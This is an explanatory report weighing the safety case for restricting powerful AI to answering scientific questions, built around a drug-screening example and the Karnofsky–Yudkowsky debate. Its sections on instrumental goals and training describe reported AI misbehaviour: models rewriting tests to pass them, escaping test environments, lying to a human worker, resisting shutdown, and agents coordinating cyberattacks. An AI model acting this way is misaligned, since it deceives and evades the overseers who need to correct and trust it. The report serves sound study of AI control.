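# Restricting a powerful AI to answering scientific questions: the case for and against

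## What a scientific oracle is

A scientific oracle is a powerful AI that people use only to answer scientific questions. Researchers ask it questions, and it returns predictions, explanations, proofs or designs. People then decide how to use the answers and carry out any actions themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The word also has unrelated technical uses. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given mathematical problem, according to the reference site Arbital. In prediction markets, it is a data feed that reports outcomes.

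Suppose a laboratory wants a drug against a bacterium that has become resistant to the usual antibiotics. Its chemists have a library of 1,024 candidate compounds but can test only a few, so they ask the oracle which ones to test. (The example uses 1,024 because naming one compound out of that many takes exactly ten yes-or-no digits, or bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.) The work then divides as follows.

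| Step | The AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | No part | Decide that this bacterium matters, fix the list of compounds, word the question |
| Providing data | Reads the files it receives | Choose which chemical structures and past test results to hand over |
| Answering | Estimates, for each compound, the probability that it stops the bacterium's growth, and gives reasons | Ask follow-up questions |
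| Deciding | No part | Choose which compounds to test, or set the ranking aside |
| Testing | No part | Order the compounds, grow the bacterium, measure the result |
| Using the result | No part | Decide whether the measurements go back into training |

The table shows who does what but doesn't specify what kind of system the middle column describes. Writers on oracles have had quite different systems in mind.

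### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into four types, including oracles, genies and sovereigns. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue broad, possibly very long-term objectives. Given the laboratory's problem, an oracle would name some compounds. A genie told to find out which compounds work would order them, run the tests, report the results and stop. A sovereign might have the standing task of reducing deaths from resistant infections, and would decide for itself whether to pursue new drugs, vaccines or cleaner hospitals.

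These types can imitate one another. An oracle asked for the easiest way to get a command carried out may give step-by-step instructions, or even the source code for a genie. A genie that is only ever commanded to answer questions is in practice an oracle. Bostrom therefore distinguished the types by the precautions each allows, not by what each could ultimately bring about. Operators can box an oracle by confining it physically and limiting its communication channels. Boxing suits a genie only in part, since a genie needs access to the world to do its job, and does not suit a sovereign at all.

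Bostrom's remaining type is the tool, a system not built to pursue goals. He was responding to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a charity concerned with AI risk, used Google Maps as its model of a tool. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can follow, alter or ignore. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well on P. Karnofsky thought tools were much safer than agents, which bears on whether to build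 an oracle at all.

A tool AI computes options and displays them for a person to use or discard, but does not carry them out. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. An oracle may or may not be a tool, because an oracle is defined by what the system outputs, while Karnofsky defined a tool by how the program works inside. Karnofsky complained that writers on oracles tended to assume an agent trapped in a box. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, wrote that an oracle might be a tool without agent-like traits, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Grace also separated goal-directedness from oversight, the degree to which people have a continuing say in what the system does, because an AI can lack oversight without pursuing a goal. Her example was an AI that constantly reads scientific papers and writes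 good popular science books, with nobody supervising it and no particular outcome that it works towards.

Terms vary between authors. The LessWrong entry reports a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser in which only goal-driven agents count as true AIs, and everything else that answers questions is an "oracular non-AI". The second group contains advisors, question-answerers and predictors. The laboratory could ask an advisor what to do about the infection, ask a question-answerer which compounds stop the bacterium, or have a predictor give a probability for each possible reading of each test. All three systems only answer, but the chemists hand over more of the judgement to an advisor than to a predictor.

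### Three ingredients of agency

A later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), offers terms for distinguishing these cases. It treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which this report calls means to act. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Means to act are whatever lets a system change the world directly, such as network access, code execution, money, accounts and laboratory robots. The paper's extreme case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot affect anything.

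Goal-directedness is harder to define. On their account, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has learned only to match its probabilities to its observations does not qualify, but it has a preference if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. By that standard, a model that reports its best estimate for each of the 1,024 compounds has no preference about which of them work. If the developers double the penalty for overlooking an effective compound, they introduce a modest preference.

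Bengio and colleagues held that an AI needs all three ingredients to pose the danger of humans losing control of it, so that removing any one would deal with most of that danger. One way is to limit intelligence, which is what makes a pocket calculator harmless, but a scientific oracle has to be intelligent to be worth having. That leaves the other two, and the phrase "it only answers questions" can describe three different arrangements:

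- The system has goals but no means to act beyond its answers. Bostrom described a version of this: an AI with the final goal of answering truthfully and without manipulation, which works from a stored body of information within a fixed number of computational steps and terminates after a single question.
- The system has no goals, but its answers take effect without a person in between. A pure predictor ranks the compounds, and a short script orders the top twenty from a supplier. The model only answers, while the laboratory's system as a whole acts.
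- The system has neither. A predictor without goals sends its answers to people and nowhere else. Scientist AI, the design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in the same paper, aims at this.

Which arrangement someone has in mind affects almost everything else about the design. A system without network access may still have a goal that shapes its answers, while a script can still place orders using the answers of a system trained to have no goals. A system that people consult can never completely lack the means to act, because people read its answers and react to them. Bengio and colleagues therefore counted interaction with human operators as an affordance.

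Goals matter here because a system that has one tends to acquire instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with almost any other goal. Bengio and colleagues named self-preservation, self-improvement, control over one's surroundings and knowledge of them; Bostrom's list also includes acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals from being changed. Suppose the laboratory's AI had the goal of identifying the effective compounds as accurately as possible. More computing time and data would help. Being switched off halfway through would hinder it, so a sufficiently capable planner would have a reason to avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving and its task concerns only bacteria. This reasoning applies only to a system that has a goal and plans towards it.

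### How developers make current models

Whether an AI has goals depends largely on how its developers trained it. Current general-purpose models are neural networks, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this happens in stages, including pre-training, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

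At this stage, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. It assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that did. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one hundredth. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce these penalties. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may or may not answer a question.

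Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers may train it further on selected examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward or penalty for each output and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects people's preferences among outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and programming, the reward depends on whether the output is correct. For the compound question, developers could reward rankings that a chemist finds sensible or rankings that laboratory measurements confirm.

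Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models and more pre-training, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

Bengio and colleagues consider a language model a predictor rather than a goal-directed system if it has learned only the distribution of human text. Developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards, when they tune it to follow instructions and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. An ordinary chat assistant can therefore have goals even if it can act only through its replies.

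### One model as answerer and as agent

Whether a model serves as an oracle depends on the software around it as well as its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The software that matters most for an oracle is the scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, connects it to tools and controls what happens to its outputs.

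In the laboratory, a scaffold might give the model a text that states the aim of finding an effective compound and lists the available tools. When the model outputs a request for a supplier's catalogue, the scaffold fetches the catalogue and adds it to the model's next input. When the model outputs an order, the scaffold submits it, and the loop continues until test results come back. The model produces only text, as it would for a chemist at a keyboard, but the model and scaffold together are an agent. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that even a base model can be used this way, because when it is given a text that states a goal, it writes what a person with that goal would probably have written.

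Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argued that a model may behave quite differently inside a scaffold, because its inputs, possible outputs, interaction with the environment and internal processing all differ from those of the bare model. In their invented example of a typical test, the tester tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it has access to the company's files, then asks whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent at work in that company would instead have to infer its replacement from a jumble of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a colleague's cheerful email about the new version and an open folder of deployment instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conceded that their evidence is preliminary and that how much behaviour changes is still an open question. Until it is settled,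 good results from testing a model as a question-answerer are weak evidence about how the same model will behave inside a scaffold.

The scaffold can also be simple. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that earlier versions had needed a complex "helper harness" to play a Pokémon video game, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished one using only raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. A program still has to send each screenshot to the model and each button press to the game, but for a task like this, a model that answers now needs little else to act. Anyone who wants to know whether a laboratory runs an oracle therefore has to inspect the code and the connections as well as the model.

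### The order of the work

Someone setting up a scientific oracle first has to decide whether an oracle is preferable to an agent. They then have to choose questions whose answers people can check, and find a way to reward accuracy without also rewarding influence over events. If the system is to be a predictor with no goals of its own, they have to train it to be one, and then engineer it so that it has no means to act. Once the answers reach people, the risks include human error, overreliance and deliberate misuse. They also have to consider what research loses when the system cannot act, and whether a laboratory will keep the restriction after its rivals have dropped theirs.

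## Deciding to build an oracle instead of an agent

The argument for restricting a powerful AI to answers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Most of what advanced AI can give science is information.
2. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, has to act in order to do serious harm.
3. People can reject an answer before it has any effect, but they may be unable to reverse an act.
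4. Therefore a system that only answers keeps much of the benefit, at less risk than an agent of the same ability.

The first premise is empirical, and it holds better in some fields than in others. A correct proof gives a mathematician nearly everything she asked for, but the laboratory that receives a ranking of its 1,024 compounds still has to grow the bacterium and test them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on AI beyond the human level, accepts that a system might reach superhuman performance without being an agent, but predicts that the systems with the most impact will probably be autonomous agents.

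Whether the second premise is true depends partly on what counts as acting. If giving an answer counts, the premise is true but useless, because an oracle acts too. If only what the system does by itself counts, the premise is an empirical claim, and recent events give it some support. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. A system with no means to act could not have done any of this itself.

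The premise holds only if the oracle's answers go to people who exercise judgement. In one of the incidents, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the goal came from another AI agent, not from a human. An oracle whose answers went to agents could pass on a goal in the same way, even with no means to act of its own, because doing so takes only a message.

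The third premise combines an engineering fact, that an answer can sit on a screen until someone uses it, with an empirical bet that people will recognise the bad answers. How likely they are to do so depends on the question. Chemists can test twenty recommended compounds to find out which fail, but they have no comparable test for a ten-year research plan. Reading an answer can also have effects, because a prediction becomes one of the causes of the events it describes once somebody acts on it, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out.

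The conclusion is only comparative, as it was in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which found that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites that paper for the more pessimistic claim that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety. Both can be true, because restricting an AI to answering questions can lower the risk and still leave it too high. How much it lowers the risk depends largely on whether the system has aims of its own.

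### Separating the calculation from the act

Karnofsky argued in 2012 that a powerful AI could be built as a tool, which displays the best action it finds, instead of an agent, which executes it. His argument depends on the program calculating the best action in a separate step. A programmer can then write an instruction to display the result where an agent would have an instruction to execute it. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes before the user drives. Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its top candidate answers and their scores instead of giving an answer itself. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run this way. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence itself involves considering and scoring possible actions before executing any.

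In the laboratory, a tool would print the 1,024 probabilities from highest to lowest, while an agent would order the top twenty compounds from a supplier. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and the two programs may differ by only a few lines of code.

Karnofsky drew a stronger conclusion from this than the three premises support. They allow that the system might do harm if it could, but he held that a tool has no motive to do harm, because an instruction to calculate or display something is not an instruction to maximise something in the world. A tool might misunderstand the question and rank the wrong compound first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deliberately deceive its users.

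Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. One was that scoring options well may require more data, and collecting data is a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its existing data as fixed and, if more would help, outputs a recommendation of what to collect and why. People could later let it skip particular reviews that had proved unnecessary. Others had told him that powerful AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that the result would inevitably be an agent. He doubted both claims, and suggested that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds, then stop and produce another tool.

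His answer on data collection has its own risk, because each review that people drop moves the system a little closer to an agent, even though dropping it may seem sensible at the time.

### The search behind a good answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity Karnofsky was criticising, had already objected to oracles in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). People often told him that an AI that only answered questions would not need goals. He replied that it would need them to decide what information to acquire, which problem-solving strategies to use, and which of all possible responses to give. People overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not notice wanting to answer, or that the answer depends on a complicated brain and a well-made watch.

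Brilliant answers make up a tiny fraction of possible answers, so Yudkowsky concluded that whatever finds them must be a powerful optimisation process. He considered such a process dangerous if it did not share human values, even if it only "wants to answer questions". In one of his examples, it fills the universe with tiny users asking questions that take little effort to answer.

Yudkowsky said that specifying an oracle was a hard alignment problem in itself, though he did not say that building one was impossible. For example, developers might give the AI the goal of affecting the world only through its answers. But a running computer moves electrons and perhaps spins a disk, and these movements have slight gravitational effects outside the room. No system can meet this goal as stated, so someone has to define which effects count.

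The best reply to the 2008 argument is that a powerful search need not be a search for ways to change the world. A model may perform an enormous calculation to estimate whether compound 417 works, but if training selected only for agreement with measurements, the calculation is optimised for accuracy. By the standard of Bengio and colleagues, such a model has no preference about whether the compound works. The usual picture of superintelligence is a mind inside a rational agent pursuing a goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) similarly traced this picture to an idealised model of human decision makers. Some systems may fit the picture, but a system's intelligence alone does not show that it does.

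Yudkowsky's remaining point is that the system must acquire information. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which develops the Scientist AI design, separates that work from the predictor. People, or explicit scaffold code that they can audit, decide when to search a database, and the predictor receives the results as further information. If a trained component chooses the searches, it should be scored only on whether they improve the answer to the current question, regardless of what happens in the world afterwards. The paper leaves the design of a fully agentic version to other work. Its proposal answers the objection in principle, if developers can train such a predictor.

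Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the best action. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky pointed out that not even Google Maps checks every possible route. A practical planner uses shortcuts, so its recommendation depends on which plans the shortcuts find as well as on the goal people gave it.

A program can score all 1,024 compounds and sort them for the laboratory. If the laboratory instead asks for a whole research strategy against resistant infections, and a strategy consists of only twenty decisions with ten options each, there are 10²⁰ possible strategies. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to score them all. The planner therefore has to leave almost every strategy unexamined, and its users see only the strategies its shortcuts find.

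Having a person carry out the plan may not make it safe either. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an oracle recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but its users cannot verify that the protein will fold as predicted. They might then require plans to be understandable, but a program that chooses among explanations by predicting how people will respond has begun to optimise over people. In another example, which Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near because it predicts that the patient will respond by suicide, which would make the reply true and end the disease at no cost.

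Karnofsky replied in the comments by proposing a procedure. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent, as a test case because it is precisely defined. A program would use a fixed method, with no goal of its own, to compute AIXI's best policy and print it in readable form. The program would answer questions about the policy's effects but contain no code for implementing it. People would inspect the policy, adjust the goal it served, and repeat until the result looked safe and desirable, and only then implement it by other means. Karnofsky thought such experiments would work better than trying to prove a design safe before running anything.

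Yudkowsky doubted that the printing step was possible. AIXI predicts what it will observe by combining a vast number of programs, and its users don't know what the parts of those programs represent. Even with a more readable system, something has to choose which effects to report, because every action has too many to list. He imagined two plans for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program has no information that she values the music, its report may omit the loss.

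Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such difficulties. Google Maps, for example, does not think like a person, but its map shows what a route involves. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was much too simple a comparison. He preferred the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve film recommendations. That entry blended 107 algorithms, and it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for doing so, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had tested this.

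Their disagreement matters less for the compounds. The chemists asked for one number per compound, and they know that a substance that kills bacteria may also poison patients, so they can ask about toxicity separately and test for it. The side effects of a research strategy are harder to list. It might increase resistance, take money from vaccines or require work with dangerous strains, and reviewers would have to think of each possibility themselves or rely on the program's answer to include it.

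None of this makes an agent preferable, because an agent needs the same search to find its plan and then carries the plan out without waiting for anyone to read it. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a planning oracle might be the right suggestion. His main conclusion was that building one would require much the same specialists and solve much the same problems as building a safe agent, which weakens the idea that an oracle is an easy alternative.

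### A plan to turn the tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, raised a more specific problem with plans in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). He imagined people asking a tool AI for the best way to reach some goal with the resources they control. A good plan uses those resources effectively, and the AI itself may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

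This outcome need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated scheme, or the plan could involve copying the software into an agent's design. The plan might also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would effectively make the tool an agent.

Armstrong's title refers to wanting, but most of his argument does not require the tool to want anything. A route planner ranks the motorway first if it is fastest, without wanting anyone to take it. Similarly, a tool could rank its own conversion into an agent first because that plan scores best. Armstrong also suggests that the tool might mislead people about this part of the plan, which would require it to have preferences about what they do. Karnofsky's reply that a tool has no motive to deceive therefore answers only the suggestion about misleading people.

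Another commenter replied that people could tell the tool to do a limited task and stop, just as someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not get the route to Timbuktu. Armstrong responded that telling the tool to suggest a plan and stop does not prevent the plan from creating an agent. He added that telling the future agent to stop would not help much either, because stopping a program's current calculation does not undo or limit its effects on the world. He conceded that his example was a toy one, and that how far it applied to real systems was a much longer question.

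The problem hardly arises in the compound case, because the AI can only answer with one of 1,024 chemicals. It does arise when the AI is asked for a research strategy. Connecting the model to laboratory robots and letting it choose each experiment could be an excellent way to find antibiotics, and an honest tool would then recommend it. The laboratory can refuse an explicit recommendation, but it may be giving up the most effective plan available. It could also rule out in advance any plan that gives the AI more control, but someone would then have to recognise the less obvious ones, such as a plan in which the researchers gradually stop disagreeing with the tool.

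### Training for hard problems

In 2012, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were arguing about programs that people would write step by step. Developers now train large neural networks, so they cannot find the line of code that executes an action and delete it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) base much of their objection on this in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs tend to become more driven and behave more like agents, whatever the developers call them or want them to be.

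The evidence comes from models that are now old. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by directly returning the expected values or by changing the tests. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The earlier GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

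These cases show that training can produce persistence and deception that nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence about oracles in general, because the developers had trained these models to complete tasks and follow instructions, not to be pure predictors. But removing the models' ability to act would not have prevented all of this behavior. GPT-4 influenced the worker by writing a false sentence, which an oracle could also do. A model that has learned to satisfy the test instead of solving the problem can do so in an answer as easily as in an action.

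Karnofsky later took this kind of difficulty more seriously. In September 2016 he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a summary of his longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. His 2012 proposal had relied on people being able to see how a program reached its results, and he now thought that reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, made this extremely hard. He still believed the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

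Commercial products have since blurred the distinction further. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* observes that an AI answering a question in a browser window may first have to plan its research, carry it out and deal with errors along the way. The developer therefore had to train a system that can pursue a task through several steps, even though the user just sees an answer.

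The laboratory's question determines how much of this it needs. To train a model to estimate probabilities about compounds, developers can take past measurements and reward each estimate according to how well it matched the result. Because each estimate is scored separately, the model gains nothing by persisting through obstacles. Training a model to devise research strategies is harder, since the true result may take ten years. Developers could reward strategies that experts find convincing, which favours persuasion, or reward success in long simulated projects, which favours the persistence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

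A laboratory may ask its question about compounds of a general-purpose model that already has whatever drives its earlier training gave it. Asking a narrow question does not remove those drives, but it limits their effect and makes a bad answer easier to notice. Suppose the model gives each of its top twenty compounds a 60% chance of working. The chemists should expect about twelve successes. If the estimates were right and the compounds independent of one another, two or fewer successes would occur about five times in a million, so the chemists would have good reason to stop trusting the model after one round of tests. They would learn much less from a failed strategy, and much later, because they could blame bad luck, poor execution or a change in the bacteria.

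The laboratory can still get part of what it wanted by asking the oracle about parts of the strategy. Its researchers could draft several plans, ask for narrower estimates, such as the chance that a given screening method will find at least one usable compound within a year, and then choose a plan themselves. But they would miss any strategy that none of them would have thought of, and finding one may have been the main reason for asking a more capable mind. The case for an oracle that gives estimates is therefore fairly strong, but most of the objections to agents also apply to an oracle that supplies whole plans.

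### An oracle as a temporary step

Some supporters want the restriction to be temporary. Developers would first build an oracle, then use its answers to work out how to align an agent before building one. Karnofsky suggested this in 2012. He thought a powerful tool could help so much with designing a safe agent that it might make all earlier work on the subject obsolete. Researchers could inspect the oracle's reasoning and test a proposed goal by asking what an agent with that goal would do, before building it.

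Yudkowsky objected that an oracle able to answer "What AI should we build?" correctly would already need to understand what people value and what would count as a good outcome. He doubted that anyone could write a program known to answer such a question correctly without first solving much of the problem the question poses.

Yudkowsky and Soares added two arguments in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, about AI companies' plans to have AIs do alignment research. They expect that an AI able to solve alignment would have to understand intelligence much better than human scientists do, and would therefore be capable enough to be dangerous, strategic and deceptive. They also doubt that researchers could tell a correct solution from a mistaken one or a trap. If developers keep rejecting proposals because they find flaws, the AI may eventually produce a flawed proposal that is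 too complicated for them to find the flaws.

Both arguments are strongest against asking an oracle for a complete solution. Much alignment research consists of smaller problems, some of which resemble the compound question. Researchers might have 1,024 measurements of a network's internal activity and ask the oracle which best predict that the network is about to give a false answer. They could test each recommendation on networks deliberately trained to lie and discard those recommendations that failed. An oracle could be useful for this without surpassing every human scientist, and a wrong answer would mostly waste time. Nobody knows whether solving enough of these problems would make it possible to build a safe agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the remaining part to be the hard one.

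The last step also depends more on the third premise than ordinary research does. A chemist can throw away a compound that tests badly, but developers who accept a subtly wrong answer about alignment may discover the mistake only after they have used it to build an agent and given that agent the means to act. Rejecting the answer at that point would not undo the consequences. Besides getting good answers, developers who use an oracle this way have to decide beforehand which test results would justify building the agent, and be prepared to go on without one if those results never come.

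## Choosing questions whose answers can be checked

People can reject an oracle's bad answer only if they can tell it is bad, so anyone setting up an oracle should consider how hard it would be to detect a wrong answer to each question. The table ranks five kinds of answer from easiest to hardest to check, with examples from the laboratory's work on resistant bacteria.

| Kind of answer | Example | How people check it | Rough cost of one check |
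|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof, written as code, that a dosing program never exceeds a set limit | Run a proof checker and read the statement | Computing time and some expert reading |
| Computation | The simulated strength with which compound 417 binds to a bacterial protein | Repeat the simulation with independent software | Hours or days of computing |
| Laboratory measurement | Compound 417 stops the bacterium's growth | Grow the bacterium with and without it | A day or two of a technician's work |
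| Clinical outcome | A drug based on compound 417 cures more patients than the current treatment | Run a randomised trial | Years, hundreds of patients, often millions of dollars |
| Policy advice | Hospitals should hold the new drug in reserve | Adopt the policy and watch resistance rates | A decade or more, perhaps without a clear result |

The order is only approximate. For example, a proof in ordinary prose can take a specialist far longer to check than a proof in code. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems, and notes that correctness in such specialised work is hard to establish without expert review.

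Checking a clinical answer also puts patients at risk, because some have to take the drug before anyone knows whether it works. Policy advice is even harder to check, because a country cannot go back and try the alternative, and no measurement can settle how much a cure today is worth compared with one in twenty years.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

The best questions for an oracle take enormous effort to answer and very little to check. One multiplication confirms that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but finding those factors by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions. The gap grows quickly with the size of the problem. Suppose that none of the laboratory's 1,024 compounds works alone, but some combination of five does. There are about 9 trillion such combinations. The chemists could never try them all, but if the oracle names one, they can test it overnight.

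A single experiment can show that a combination works, but not that it is the best one. If the oracle answers that no combination works, the chemists would need 9 trillion experiments to check. They should therefore ask for an example they can test wherever possible, and treat any claim that a combination is the best, or that none works, as unchecked.

Mathematics is unusual because negative and universal claims can also be easy to check. A proof that no solution exists covers every case, and a checker only has to follow its steps.

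### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a user writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. Lean verifies that each step follows from earlier steps, definitions or the basic axioms. If the code passes, the theorem as stated follows from the axioms. This suits an oracle very well, since people don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof.

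Lean's guarantee covers only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false.

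That mistake would be caught, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the theorem would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a one-line proof. An oracle that wrote both the statement and the proof could make this mistake, or do it deliberately. People should therefore write the formal statement themselves before they ask for a proof, or at least read it closely afterwards.

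How much they have to read depends on the theorem. One of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) observes that the formal statement of this result is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which leaves little room to rig the statement. The proof takes up a 199-page paper.

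The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof, but the relevant definitions fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that the formal statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

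Well-checked shared definitions make statements shorter and easier to read, but they take time to write. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) supported a large formalisation effort but were deeply concerned by calls to finish it as quickly as possible. They thought doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine. He ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a checker accept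 an invalid proof. These are ordinary engineering problems, much smaller than judging a long argument by eye.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They concern 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues reported that, by OpenAI's own count, the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That would be about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

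Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly converted to between $100 and $1,000. A month earlier, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had needed 10,000 agents and millions of dollars, according to a *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

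This is the strongest recent evidence that an AI can contribute a great deal to science just by answering questions. The model needed no laboratory, budget or authority over anyone to produce these results, and OpenAI's staff could read each paper before deciding whether to publish it.

The release is weaker evidence about oracles as a design. OpenAI called the system an agent, and it may have run programs or used other tools while it worked. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained about how little OpenAI had disclosed and wrote that outsiders could not tell whether the model produced each proof in one attempt or went back and forth with Lean. The release therefore shows how valuable the answers can be, but not that a system with no means to act could have found them.

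About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without it might contain errors, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they considered normal at the frontier of mathematics. That brought the number of papers with known faults to 17, or 2.4% of the total, after only four days of outside reading.

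The withdrawals also show how an error can spread when answers build on one another. Another paper in the release deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether a single procedure could decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two new results from other papers in the release. A mathematician who checked all 62 pages would still need to check those two papers to know whether the theorem was true.

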